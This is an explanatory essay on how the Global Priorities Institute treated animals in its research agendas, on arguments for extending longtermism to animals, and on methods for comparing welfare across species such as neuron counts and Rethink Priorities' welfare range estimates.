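# The Global Priorities Institute on animals and the long-term future

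## What did the Global Priorities Institute ask and publish about animals?

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that studied how people with limited money and time can do the most good, considered impartially. It opened in 2018 and worked in philosophy, economics and psychology. The philosopher Hilary Greaves was its founding director, and the economist Eva Vivalt wrote about succeeding her in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. Over seven years, GPI's researchers published in academic journals, ran a working paper series that also took papers from outsiders, and held 20 workshops. The institute closed at the end of July 2025.

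GPI grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out where their help will achieve most. Much of this involves choosing among cause areas, which are broad problems that people can give money or work to. Shortly before the institute opened, Greaves and MacAskill (2017), in *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, listed the three that the movement then favoured: global health and development, farm animal welfare, and the reduction of existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects.

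The institute became better known for longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The argument is that if a harm or benefit matters equally whenever it occurs, and far more lives lie ahead than exist today, then the most important effects of what people do now may be on the distant future. In 2017, Greaves and MacAskill used a more demanding definition, on which effects on the distant future are what mainly determine the value of present actions.

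Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure, pain or nausea. A being has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, which is how the NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy's *Research Agenda* uses the term. On most views a dog has moral standing, while a painting may matter only because people love it. Many philosophers think that sentience gives a being moral standing, though GPI's philosophers later treated this as an open question.

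### The questions of 2017

Greaves and MacAskill gave animals about two pages, including readings. They first asked which entities besides humans, who presumably have moral value, also have it, such as animals, insects, the natural environment or artificial intelligence. Anyone dividing a budget also has to know how much each being's wellbeing counts, for example how a hen's compares with a person's. They asked whether brain size is a reasonable proxy in such comparisons and, if it isn't, how to do better.

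Scientists can measure brain size, which makes it an attractive basis for deciding how much an animal counts, but it can give large groups of small animals a great deal of weight. A group's total weight is the number of members multiplied by the weight of each, so if a creature with a thousandth of a human's brain counts for a thousandth as much, a million such creatures count for as much as a thousand people. Carl Shulman reports in the title of one of the blog posts on the 2017 reading list that various formulas for weighting by brain favour wild insects over farmed land animals. A donor who adopted brain size as a cautious rule for comparing pigs with people could therefore end up funding work on insects.

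The next questions were which farm and wild animals live above the zero level, the point of lifetime welfare below which a life is worse for its subject than no life, and which live below it. The answers can reverse practical advice. Suppose people eat fewer eggs and farmers breed fewer hens. This prevents bad lives if caged hens live below the zero level, but means fewer good lives if they live above it. Whether having fewer good lives is a loss depends on one's population axiology, a theory of which populations are better than others. It is a loss under totalism, which holds that one population is better than another if and only if its total welfare is higher. Someone who thinks an outcome can only be worse if it is worse for somebody will reply that a hen who never exists has lost nothing. Greaves and MacAskill therefore asked what the different axiologies imply here.

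Greaves and MacAskill had a more concrete request for economists. Standard economic models include animal welfare, if at all, only through human preferences, so a hen's suffering counts only if people care about it, for example by paying more for free-range eggs. Greaves and MacAskill wanted a rigorous model that embraces anti-speciesism, the refusal to discount a being's interests merely because of its species. They also wanted to know how much such a model would change economists' conclusions, for example about agriculture. The reading list included an informal piece on agricultural economics and animals by Vivalt, the future director, and Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan. Kuruc and McFadden (2021) provided such a model a few years later in *Monetizing the Externalities of Animal Agriculture*, which put animals into the welfare function of a climate-economy model. Kevin Kuruc was a GPI research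 affiliate.

Greaves and MacAskill also asked how much producing more or fewer of one kind of animal affects the number of other animals that come into existence, on farms and in the wild. Another of their questions was how eating farmed meat compares with eating hunted meat in its effects on welfare.

The question that is most awkward for other cause areas is the "rich meat eater" problem. Saving people's lives, or making them richer, leads to more meat production. If the extra animals have bad lives, some of the good done for people comes at the animals' expense, and in principle the harm could exceed the good. Greaves and MacAskill put no symbols to this, but the comparison has roughly the following shape:

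net value = H + I − (n × y × d × w)

Here H is the benefit to the people helped and I is the value of all other indirect effects. The bracket is the cost to animals: n is the number of additional farmed animals, y the years each one lives, d how far below the zero level a year of such a life falls, and w the animal's moral weight, or how much a given amount of its experience counts compared with the same amount of a human's. Among the other questions on the 2017 list, those about farm production bear on n, the one about the zero level on d, and the one about brain size on w. If farmed animals have good lives, d is negative and, for a totalist, the additional animals are an extra reason to save people.

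Greaves and MacAskill countered that saving lives also has good indirect effects, such as contributions to innovation and infrastructure, and then asked which consideration is larger. Their reply is incomplete because they are only saying that the indirect effects may be large. Innovation can also harm or help animals, because it includes better methods of intensive farming as well as better substitutes for meat.

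Another possible response to the rich meat eater problem appears elsewhere in the same agenda. Many people in health ethics hold that a decision about treatment should consider only the patient's direct medical need. On that view, nobody should weigh a sick child's treatment against the chickens she will later eat. But the principle also excludes indirect benefits, and most of the far-future effects that longtermists care about are indirect. It is hard to see how someone could use the principle to answer the rich meat eater problem and then drop it when defending longtermism.

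The 2017 questions on wild animals were brief. Some effective altruists ranked improving the lives of animals in nature among the most important causes, and Greaves and MacAskill asked how strong the case for this was and what, if anything, could feasibly be done. They noted that wild animal suffering, the suffering of animals in nature from causes such as hunger, disease, parasites and predators, had received very little academic discussion. Their reading list included Yew-Kwang Ng's 1995 proposal for a "welfare biology" and a draft by Nicolas Delon and Duncan Purves, *Wild animal suffering is intractable*.

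The question that connects animals to longtermism was in a different part of the agenda, on indirect effects. According to Greaves and MacAskill, effective altruists quite commonly believed that taking long-run effects into account strengthens the case for helping humans rather than animals. A plausible reason is that a healthier or better educated person may contribute to lasting institutions and inventions, while a hen with more space does not obviously change anything after her death. Greaves and MacAskill did not defend the belief but asked for it to be assessed. They also asked how large the long-term effects of small present benefits are, using saving a life and improving the conditions of caged hens as examples, and whether such effects could rival those of reducing extinction risk.

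### Animals in the later agendas

Little more than a year later, in February 2019, *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019) made longtermism the main focus and moved animal welfare to an appendix. The appendix listed areas that would further GPI's mission but that the institute was not working on, "for reasons of capacity and focus". Greaves and colleagues expected longtermism to remain the main focus for at least two years. Despite setting animal welfare aside, they introduced longtermism by pointing to the potential vastness of the future history of "sentient life", a phrase that includes a great many animals.

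By November 2024, animals were back in the main text of the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda. The *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) has four parts, on the long-term future, mind and value, artificial intelligence, and general issues in prioritisation. It discusses animals most in "Mind and Value", alongside digital minds, which are computer systems that might one day have morally significant mental states. The philosophers paired the two because an impartial decision-maker has to know which beings merit consideration, and there may be enormous numbers of candidates of both kinds.

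Here the 2017 question about which entities matter became several questions about why anything matters, including how closely moral standing is tied to sentience. Some philosophers think consciousness is enough for moral standing, even without any good or bad feeling. Others base it on certain kinds of desire or agency that may not require consciousness. All these views can grant standing to humans, but they differ about other minds. For instance, if a simple kind of desire is enough, an insect might have moral standing even if it feels nothing.

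Global Priorities Institute philosophers also made the question about brain size more specific. They mentioned total neuron count, the proportion of neurons that process emotion, learning ability and cognitive complexity as possible guides to comparing species, but saw enormous obstacles to doing so reliably. They were wary of judgements about the zero level. Writers on animals sometimes claim that most farmed or wild animals have lives not worth living, and the philosophers observed that such claims often rest on "intuitive conjectures". They asked whether anyone could find a principled scientific and philosophical basis for deciding whether the typical American broiler chicken or Atlantic cod would have been better off never existing. The same caution applies to the rich meat eater problem, which depends on this kind of judgement.

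Animal ethics as a topic in its own right comes near the end, under "Other Cause Areas", a section for issues that did not fit the main categories. The philosophers wrote there that work to improve animal welfare could be enormously valuable, given how many animals there are and how badly people treat them. Their questions were these:

- Which animals matter morally, how, and why?
- What makes it the case that an animal has a given level of wellbeing, and can we compare levels between species?
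- Do some farmed animals have lives worth living, and could it be beneficial to raise more of them? What are the welfare levels of wild animals?
- Which economic, institutional and regulatory changes would do most for farmed animals, and how can we tell whether they are cost-effective?
- Do animals have rights, so that wellbeing is not all that matters?
- Is the existence of a species valuable in itself, and should we value animals as individuals or as parts of an ecosystem?

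The 2024 list includes questions about rights and species that the 2017 animal section did not. It omits the rich meat eater problem and the question of whether long-run effects favour humans, both of which were in the 2017 section.

Other research questions still covered the substance of the rich meat eater problem without naming it. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024), the economists asked about the marginal social value of a larger population. They listed "animal welfare concerns" and resource depletion among the possible costs, and greater production of ideas among the benefits. The philosophers asked whether long-term growth in income per head raises or lowers overall welfare once animals count. Both questions are about whole economies over long periods, whereas the 2017 version was mainly about the effects of a donation.

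### What GPI published

GPI published far less about animals than these questions might suggest. None of the 111 titles in *All GPI working papers* mentions animals. Neither does any philosophy title in GPI's closing list of publications, which has nine entries under "Digital Minds". The list's psychology section has one title that does, a 2024 paper by Mariola Paruzel-Czachura, GPI's Lucius Caviola and others, which replicates and extends the finding that children value animals more than adults do.

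Titles are a crude measure. Andreas Mogensen's papers on welfare, for example, address questions that arise in any comparison between species. The closing list also has a separate "Animal Welfare" heading under economics publications, so the economists presumably did more on the subject than the working papers suggest. GPI also contributed to some research that it did not publish. Espinosa and Treich, two economists in France, thanked participants in a GPI workshop for comments on their case for a levy on meat based on animal welfare. Still, none of the papers by the philosophers, who had asked most of the questions, was openly devoted to whether longtermism should include animals.

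*The Case for Animal-Inclusive Longtermism* (2024), which argues that longtermists are mistaken to neglect animals, came from outside GPI. Gary David O'Brien, a philosopher then at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, published it in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*. The charity Animal Ethics funded it, and O'Brien stated that the views were his own. He does not mention GPI in his acknowledgements, and the paper appears in neither the institute's closing list nor its working paper series, which was open to outside authors. It replies to longtermists, including those at GPI. The same argument forms the fourth of five papers in his thesis, *Wild animal suffering and human responsibility*, which is mostly about whether and how humans should intervene in nature.

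GPI is more closely connected to one other work on the question, the chapter *Longtermism and animals* by Heather Browning and Walter Veit, two philosophers from outside the institute. They argue that longtermists must explicitly include animals in their deliberations. The chapter appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025). David Thorstad, Jacob Barrett and Greaves, all of whom the institute lists as staff, edited the book.

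## Does the argument for longtermism apply to animals?

O'Brien (2024) did not offer longtermists a new reason to care about the future. He took the argument they already use, reduced it to four premises, and asked whether any of them is true of humans but false of animals. The premises are these:

- Temporal Neutrality: the intrinsic value of good and bad things doesn't depend on when they happen. An hour of intense suffering is as bad in a billion years as it is tomorrow.
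- Big Future: the long-term future could be astronomically large, both in how long it lasts and in how many individuals live in it, so it could be extremely good or extremely bad.
- Beneficence: in general, we ought to help others and promote good outcomes effectively when the cost to ourselves is not too high.
- Causal Efficacy: there are things we can do now or soon that have a significant chance of making the long-term future better or worse.

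O'Brien concludes that we ought to try to improve the distant future wherever we can reasonably expect to succeed and would do more good that way than with short-term help. Because of the last condition, someone could accept all four premises for animals and still find that the best thing to do for hens is to get them out of cages this year.

For simplicity, O'Brien assumed hedonism about animal welfare, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make an animal's life go well or badly. He also assumed that all vertebrates are sentient and that most wild animals have bad lives, with more suffering than happiness. The last assumption is controversial, but the basic argument doesn't depend on it. If most wild animals have good lives, their disappearance would be a great loss, and longtermists would still have to think about their future, but they would want more wild animals instead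 of fewer.

### Future welfare and the duty to help

Temporal Neutrality is the easiest premise to extend to animals. Denying it only for them would require a reason why a pig's pain matters less if it happens later but a person's doesn't, and O'Brien couldn't find a plausible one. He even suggested that the premise applies more strongly to animals. Some of what we owe other people comes from special relationships with family, friends or fellow citizens, and we have fewer of these with people in the distant future. If our duties to animals never came from relationships, they can't weaken in this way. But this argument concerns the strength of our obligations, whereas Temporal Neutrality concerns intrinsic value. It also won't persuade anyone who thinks we owe more to the animals we have bred than to wild ones.

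O'Brien did not separately defend Beneficence for animals, though many people would object to extending it to them. The premise is about helping "others", so someone has to show that animals count as others. Browning and Veit, in *Longtermism and animals*, treat it as uncontroversial that animal welfare counts for something. That may be enough for the premise, but it leaves open how much anyone has to do.

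Philosophers also disagree about whether to help wild animals at all. O'Brien's thesis, *Wild animal suffering and human responsibility*, lists Tom Regan, Clare Palmer and Christine Korsgaard as philosophers who would prohibit intervention in nature, while others would genetically modify wild animals on a massive scale. A philosopher who opposes intervention might still object to building factory farms on other planets, because that would harm animals, not merely fail to help them. So one can reject part of what O'Brien wants on these grounds and accept the rest.

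### How many animals will there be?

About 8 billion humans are alive today. O'Brien put the number of other vertebrates at at least 10 trillion (10^13) and perhaps more than a quadrillion (10^15), using estimates by Brian Tomasik, who writes about wild animal suffering. By these estimates, animals outnumber people by between a thousand and a hundred thousand to one. If the ratio stays roughly similar, most of the sentient beings who ever live will be animals.

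Most of these vertebrates are fish. Browning and Veit use rounder figures of 10^15 vertebrates in the oceans, 10^11 on land and 10^10 humans. Without the oceans, their ratio of vertebrates to humans drops from about 100,000 to one to about ten to one. Someone who doubts that fish are sentient can therefore still accept Big Future for animals.

The obvious objection is that wild animals are disappearing. O'Brien discussed a 2020 report by the conservation organisation WWF, which found an average decline of 68% since 1970 in the vertebrate populations it monitors. He replied that the report is about biodiversity and is compatible with a stable total number of animals. Invasive species can replace native ones, and many small animals can replace a few large ones. He granted that some causes of biodiversity loss also look like causes of a general decline in animal numbers. People might also stop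 farming animals.

O'Brien's better reply is that longtermists use the expected future population, which is the average of the possible population sizes weighted by probability, rather than the most likely one. Suppose someone is 99% sure that wild vertebrates will almost disappear, but thinks there is a 1% chance that 10 trillion of them will survive at any one time. The expected number is 1% of 10 trillion, or 100 billion, which is about twelve times the present human population of 8 billion. It would fall below 8 billion only if the person were more than 99.9% sure of the collapse. Longtermists reason the same way about humans. O'Brien quotes Greaves and MacAskill's point that a 50% chance of there being no future people only halves the expected number.

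Wilkinson accepts in a footnote to the GPI paper *How to neglect the long term* that very many animals exist now and that many times more will exist over the course of the future.

Space settlement is a harder problem for O'Brien, because the same method can count against his conclusion. If humans might one day fill thousands of planets, or create huge numbers of human-like minds on computers, then even a small chance of this adds enormously to the expected human population. Animals could then be a tiny minority even if they remained numerous. Browning and Veit admit there is "no simple reply to this", but they suggest that settlers might farm animals for protein, or create ecosystems to make a planet habitable, and that a few founding animals could soon have a great many descendants.

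A rough calculation supports O'Brien's argument. Suppose there is a 1% chance that settlers take ecosystems with them, and that these would have a thousand animals for every human, as on Earth. The expected number of animals is still ten per settler. Humans would outnumber animals in expectation only if the chance were below about one in a thousand, or if the new ecosystems had far fewer animals per human than Earth's.

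Digital minds are different because there is no natural ratio of animals to humans to carry over. O'Brien replied that people might create digital animals too. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a mouse brain about 70 million, so if the difficulty of making a mind rises in proportion to its neurons, one could make about 1,200 digital mice with the effort needed for one digital human. Somebody who wanted as much happiness as possible might prefer the mice, but only if each was capable of more than a 1,200th of a human's happiness. It also isn't clear that many people would want to create large numbers of happy digital mice. O'Brien shows that a large digital animal population can't be ruled out, but not that it would be as large as the human one.

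### Can people change the distant future of animals?

Many people who accept the other premises doubt Causal Efficacy because it is hard to predict what present actions will do in ten thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill respond by pointing to persistent states, which are states of the world that we can expect to last a very long time once reached. Human extinction is the standard example. If two persistent states differ in value, and people can now make the better one more likely, they can improve the distant future without predicting its details.

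O'Brien argued that wild animal suffering is a persistent state too. Sentient animals have existed for around half a billion years and survived several mass extinctions, and Earth will probably stay habitable for another billion years or so. The suffering also has causes that won't go away on their own, even as individual species come and go. Many animals have huge numbers of offspring, most of which soon die, and there is never enough food for all of them.

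People could easily make things worse, for example by taking wild animals to other planets. They could also send microbes there in the hope that life will develop, which is called directed panspermia, or carry them by accident on contaminated spacecraft. O'Brien thought that the power to make the future worse was enough on its own for Causal Efficacy, since people can choose not to use it. Microbes are a weaker example than wild animals because, by O'Brien's own figures, life existed on Earth for about three and a half billion years before sentient animals evolved, and on many planets they might never evolve.

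Making things better would be harder. O'Brien expects it to take decades of research on ecosystems and genetics, and he doesn't claim to know that it would succeed.

Christian Tarsney, then at GPI, sets out a stricter test in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2022). An intervention makes a lasting difference only if the better state would last and the worse state would have lasted without the intervention. Wild animal suffering meets the second condition, since it would clearly continue if nobody did anything. An improvement is less certain to last, because natural selection would keep acting on any animals that people had genetically changed. O'Brien thinks some changes would persist anyway, and mentions gene drives, which spread a trait through a population without further human effort. Keeping life off other planets looks more promising because a lifeless planet will normally stay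 lifeless if nobody contaminates it. But stopping one launch achieves little if somebody else launches a year later, so a ban and the values behind it would have to last too.

Value lock-in occurs when a society's values become so entrenched that they can hardly be changed. O'Brien thinks this could happen to speciesism, which he describes as the willingness to sacrifice animals' most important interests for people's most trivial ones. He thinks humans might begin to colonise space within a century. If they take farmed animals with them, the colonies may remain speciesist even if Earth later gives up animal farming, and may pass those values on to colonies of their own. If people abolish animal farming first, any colony that wanted to farm animals would have to restart the practice independently, with no animals to begin with. Browning and Veit add that values could also become fixed if people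 build them into powerful AI systems.

Tarsney thinks that reducing existential risk may be worth more than changing social values, because later generations can fairly easily undo a change in values, or achieve it themselves if we fail. O'Brien's argument therefore depends on values being changeable now and much harder to change later. Space colonies or AI might make them harder to change, but O'Brien, like Browning and Veit, presents this only as a possibility.

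O'Brien is hopeful that education could reduce speciesism, citing several studies as showing that it emerges between the ages of 11 and 18 and that people acquire it socially. The 2024 paper co-written by GPI's Lucius Caviola replicated the finding that children value animals more than adults do, which fits the idea that the preference for humans grows with age. But a difference between age groups doesn't by itself show that adults teach this preference, or that a different education would prevent it. And if each generation does learn its attitude to animals afresh, a later generation could also unlearn a better one, so the same evidence suggests that a change in values may be less permanent.

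Concern for animals has grown, yet their treatment has, on the whole, become worse. Browning and Veit blame population growth and the spread of intensive farming to new places. They think animals would be even worse off if attitudes had stayed the same, and mention bans on veal crates, sow stalls and battery cages. This is plausible, but it means better values have so far slowed the damage more than reversed it.

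### Why longtermists left animals out

Some longtermists gave reasons for leaving animals out, while others simply said little about them. O'Brien notes that MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* discusses present-day animals for a few pages but has little on their future, and that Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 paper on longtermism doesn't mention animals as a possible concern.

Nick Beckstead argued in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) that what matters most is the general course of our descendants' development over millions, billions and trillions of years. As O'Brien explains it, Beckstead thought that helping people is like investing capital, because the people who benefit may help others in turn, so the benefits compound. He thought that relieving the pain of an animal on a factory farm has no such further effects.

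O'Brien accepts that this may be right about pain relief, but he argues that other ways of helping animals, such as ending factory farming or replacing it with synthetic meat, would prevent suffering far into the future. The animals don't have to contribute anything, since the people who change the institution produce the lasting effect. This seems a good reply to the general claim that helping animals has only short-term value, but Beckstead's argument still counts against many of the things that animal charities do now.

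Beckstead could answer that factory farming will end anyway once substitutes are cheap and good enough, so activists can only make it end sooner. Browning and Veit say that even this would be a large gain. They report that people raise and kill about 70 billion chickens and 90 billion fish a year, so ending the practice ten years early would spare about 1.6 trillion animals. That benefit is huge but near-term, and longtermists usually claim that much larger numbers are at stake.

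O'Brien needs the stronger claim that the end of factory farming is not inevitable, and he gives some reasons for it. Consumers may still prefer "natural" meat even when synthetic meat is just as good. New uses for animals may also appear, such as breeding them for organ transplants or engineering them with weak immune systems for research. These possibilities make it hard to be sure that farming will stop, though they don't show that it will continue indefinitely.

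Another reason comes from Tarsney's GPI working paper on the epistemic challenge, not from Greaves and MacAskill. In a passage that Browning and Veit quote and reject, Tarsney writes that it is very unclear how typical longtermist projects affect animals, and that including animals would probably not change the results by "more than 1–2 orders of magnitude", a factor of ten to a hundred. Browning and Veit cite a 2020 version of the paper, and the April 2022 version has the same words in an appendix on the simplifications in his model. The version of *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that *Synthese* accepted no longer has this appendix.

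In context, the remark looks like a quick judgement. Tarsney used almost the same phrase to excuse several other simplifications, including his rough estimate of the density of stars. He gave no calculation for the point about animals, which he called "far from obvious".

A factor of a hundred would change the conclusion for only some of Tarsney's results. He compared spending a million dollars on reducing existential risk with spending it on public health in poor countries. When he allowed for small chances of large-scale space settlement and other favourable conditions, he found that reducing existential risk was more than a hundred billion times better, so dividing by a hundred would not change which option is better. When he modelled a humanity that never leaves Earth, using cautious figures, it was at most about six times better. A factor of a hundred could easily reverse that result,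 and animals are most likely to keep outnumbering people if humanity stays on Earth.

A bigger problem is that including animals could change the sign of the result as well as its size. If humanity's survival meant spreading miserable animals across the galaxy, and their suffering outweighed the good in human lives, then preventing extinction would be harmful however large the numbers were. Tarsney acknowledged that the sign of the effect on animals was unclear, so he had little reason to be confident that including them would not change his conclusions.

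He also left animals out of the near-term side of the comparison. In a footnote, he wrote that near-term work for animals is arguably more cost-effective than any near-term work for humans, but that he chose public health to avoid very uncertain comparisons. Browning and Veit point out that 10^15, a low estimate of the number of future people, is also roughly the number of vertebrates in the oceans now. They suggest that some short-term help for animals might therefore be worth more than long-term help for humans. They didn't calculate this either, and the answer also depends on how much each fish counts and how many fish anyone can help.

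A longtermist can also agree that animals matter a great deal and still put humans first, because as far as we know, only humans can deliberately make the future better for anyone, including animals. Browning and Veit discuss a similar argument, that people may have to meet their own needs before they can take care of animals. They reply that this might be true, but nobody can know without including animals in the calculation, and humans should be suspicious of conclusions that suit them so well. O'Brien partly agrees with the argument. He thinks human extinction would probably be bad for wild animals, because it would remove the only species that might one day reduce their suffering. But humans who survive with the wrong values might never do so.

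### Does the argument stop at animals?

Oskari Sivula, a philosopher in Finland, replied to O'Brien in *Long-term Future and Non-anthropocentric Value* (2025), published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*. He criticises parts of O'Brien's argument but finds merit in its core. His main complaint is that O'Brien doesn't go far enough. Sivula thinks longtermists should also consider ecological systems and all forms of life, including those that feel nothing.

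This doesn't affect the comparison between humans and animals. If ecosystems have value in themselves, their value doesn't depend on the date either, and they too may exist for a very long time. But valuing ecosystems in themselves changes what counts as a good future. O'Brien would be willing to alter ecosystems thoroughly if this made the animals in them happier, and he wants to move the public away from valuing nature only as a whole. Someone who values the ecosystem itself may consider such changes a loss, while O'Brien sees only an improvement.

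The difference is clearest in the case of other planets. In his dissertation, *Essays in space ethics* (2025), Sivula argues that there are compelling reasons to send simple organisms to lifeless planets, because life on Earth will eventually end. He also takes seriously the risk that sentient beings will evolve there and suffer, and concludes that seeding a planet could be extremely good or extremely bad. For now, he recommends caution about contaminating other planets, and O'Brien also wants to prevent contamination. But O'Brien would consider spreading animal life only once people knew how to give most animals good lives, whereas Sivula thinks the survival of life from Earth is already a reason to spread it.

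## Can welfare be compared across species?

O'Brien's case relies heavily on the number of animals, but comparing a trillion fish with a billion people also requires knowing whether a fish has moral standing, how wide its welfare range is, and whether its life is above the zero level. An animal's welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states it can be in, usually stated relative to a human's. These factors can vary independently. For example, an animal with a narrow welfare range could still have a miserable life.

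### Does moral standing require sentience?

Peter Singer argued that rocks have no moral standing because they aren't sentient, so nothing can make their existence better or worse for them. *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* (Mogensen 2024), a GPI working paper, questions whether only sentient beings can be better or worse off. Mogensen starts from the theory that a life goes well to the extent that its subject gets what it wants. Most desires are unconscious most of the time. For example, someone who wants to visit the Seychelles still wants to while thinking about something else. If a being could have desires without ever being conscious, it seems that it could also be better or worse off.

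Shelly Kagan and Gwen Bradford accept roughly this argument, but Mogensen objects that it would also apply to companies, which arguably want things too. Hardly anyone thinks that Samsung matters for its own sake. He therefore distinguishes being motivated to do something from finding it attractive. A person who politely leaves the last slice of pizza does what she is most motivated to do, but she gives up something she would have enjoyed. Mogensen thinks that only desires like her desire for the pizza affect welfare, and that they involve a positive emotion or a disposition to have one. Companies don't have emotions, so the theory no longer covers them.

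This seems to bring consciousness back in, unless emotions can be unconscious. Mogensen cites experiments in which Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The faces didn't change how people said they felt, but they changed how much thirsty people poured and drank. Perhaps the participants had unconscious emotions, or perhaps their feelings changed too slightly for them to report.

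Mogensen's argument about strong emotions relies on a thought experiment by Kagan. Kagan imagines robots that make art and raise families but feel nothing. A scientist is about to cut open a small robot when its mother runs up and begs him to stop. Kagan and Mogensen both think it would be wrong for him to continue, and Mogensen attributes this to the robots' emotions. He admits that it is hard to picture a desperate mother while remembering that she feels nothing, and he asks for only modest confidence in his conclusion.

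Fruit flies might have something like fear. Researchers repeatedly exposed them to an overhead stimulus that mimics an approaching predator. The more often it passed, the more the flies moved and hopped, and they took tens of seconds to calm down. In another experiment, flies given diazepam, an anti-anxiety drug, were more willing to explore open spaces. If this is something like fear, and unconscious fear is enough for moral standing, flies could have moral standing whether or not they are sentient. That would add a huge number of beings to the moral community without showing how much each one counts.

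### Counting neurons

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill made a rough comparison of welfare across species by weighting animals' interests by their number of neurons. Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* gives his main figures. A beetle has about 50,000 neurons, a chicken 200 million and a human 80 billion. By this measure, humans together outweigh all farmed animals, including fish, by 30 to 1, but wild fish outweigh humans by 17 to 1.

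Fabiano (2023) explains the reasoning in *Vertebrate neuron counts*, a background paper for the book. Many philosophers think moral status depends partly on cognitive capacity. Intelligence is plausibly a guide to cognitive capacity, and neuron count is a guide to intelligence. Fabiano calls neuron count an imperfect proxy, and the data are limited. For example, he found no count for cattle, so he used the count of 6.1 billion for the greater kudu, an African antelope with a brain of similar weight.

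MacAskill's figure for farmed animals is easy to check. Reason lists 25 billion chickens, 1.5 billion cows, 1 billion pigs and 100 billion farmed fish alive at any one time. Using Fabiano's neuron counts, these animals have about 2.2 × 10^19 neurons in total. Eight billion people with 80 billion neurons each have 6.4 × 10^20, or about 29 times as many. This comparison leaves out sheep. Fabiano gives them 3.1 million neurons each, presumably a slip for 3.1 billion, since the lower figure is less than a gecko's. Adding a billion sheep at the higher figure lowers the ratio to about 26. Cattle have about 40% of the farmed animals' neurons, far more than chickens, though there are about 17 chickens for every cow. So the choice of proxy also affects which farmed animals seem to matter most.

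For wild animals, the simplest approach is to ask what average weight would make the two groups equal. With 8 billion humans and O'Brien's lower figure of 10^13 wild vertebrates, the calculation is:

break-even weight = 8 × 10^9 ÷ 10^13 = 0.0008

If the average animal counts for more than 0.0008 of a human, the animals count for more than humans in total. A mouse has about one neuron for every 1,200 in a human, a ratio of roughly 0.0008. With O'Brien's higher figure of 10^15 animals, the threshold falls to 0.000008, a hundredth of the mouse's ratio.

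Most of these animals are small fish rather than mice. According to Fabiano, the overwhelming majority of fish live at least 200 metres down and weigh 5.7 grams on average. He estimates that each has 19.9 million neurons, based on the bluestreak cleaner wrasse, a reef fish of similar size. This is about 0.00023 times the number in a human. Weighted by neuron count, 10^13 fish count for less than a third as much as humanity, while 10^15 count for about 29 times as much. Fish and humanity count equally at roughly 35 trillion fish. So even someone who fully accepts neuron weighting needs a better estimate of the number of fish to say whether wild animals outweigh people.

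It is also unclear why neuron counts should be the measure. Intelligence might let an animal understand its pain better without making the pain more intense. *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn’t Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*, a post from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, considers two other arguments for using neuron counts. More neurons might produce more consciousness, or an animal might need a certain number to have morally relevant abilities at all. The post challenges the use of neuron counts, and Browning and Veit also call this use unconvincing in *Longtermism and animals*.

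People who weight animals' welfare by neuron count still have to decide how weight rises with the number of neurons. In *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*, Dusel and Wieck (2025) collected published weights for a chicken, where a human is 1. Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears gave weights of 0.017, 0.0017 and 0.000003 under different assumptions about this relationship. The smallest is the square of the middle one. People who agree about a chicken's brain can therefore give it weights that differ by a factor of more than 5,000.

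### Rethink Priorities' estimates

Rethink Priorities produced the best-known alternative, which Bob Fischer presented in *Welfare Range Estimates*. Like O'Brien, he and his colleagues assumed hedonism. They also assumed that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Under these assumptions, an animal's welfare range depends on how intense its best and worst experiences can be.

Nobody can measure that intensity directly, so the team started from theories of what pleasure and pain are for, such as drawing attention to what is important, helping animals choose between unlike options, or helping them learn. The researchers chose over 100 traits that might reflect these functions, including parental care and the ability to stop a behaviour that no longer brings a reward. They searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in 11 farmed species, built several models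 to turn the results into welfare ranges, and combined the models by simulation. They then adjusted for the probability that each species is sentient and for how fast it may experience time.

These are some of the results, with a human's welfare range as 1:

| Species | Median | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 | 0.869 |
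| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 | 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 | 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 | 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 | 0.073 |

People usually quote the median estimates for pigs and chickens, about 52% and 33% of a human's welfare range, but the low and high estimates matter as much. A chicken's range could be anywhere from about a 500th as wide as a human's to nearly as wide. Rethink Priorities calls the estimates placeholders.

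The 33% figure compares the intensity of welfare at a given moment, and people live much longer than chickens, so it doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person. Welfare ranges are more useful for comparing particular changes. In an example from Rethink Priorities, human welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a hen's from −5 to 5. If a caged hen is at −2.5 and a cage-free hen at −1.25, a year without the cage gains her 1.25 points, which is 2.5% of the 50 points that a healthy person gets from a year of life. With the median estimate of 0.332 instead of a tenth, the gain would be about 8%, or roughly a month of healthy human life per hen per year. The hens' positions on the scale are invented to illustrate the method, so the results don't estimate what cage-free farming achieves.

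Dusel and Wieck report a serious criticism of the method, which is that the same trait may not matter equally to every species. A solitary animal doesn't suffer from a lack of romantic love, and a dog might think that humans miss out on most of life because they can barely smell anything. They add that Fischer admits the traits may reflect how varied an animal's feelings are more than how intense they are. Rethink Priorities argues that variety probably doesn't matter and intensity does, so if the traits mainly track variety, a long list of them is weak evidence about how much a chicken can suffer.

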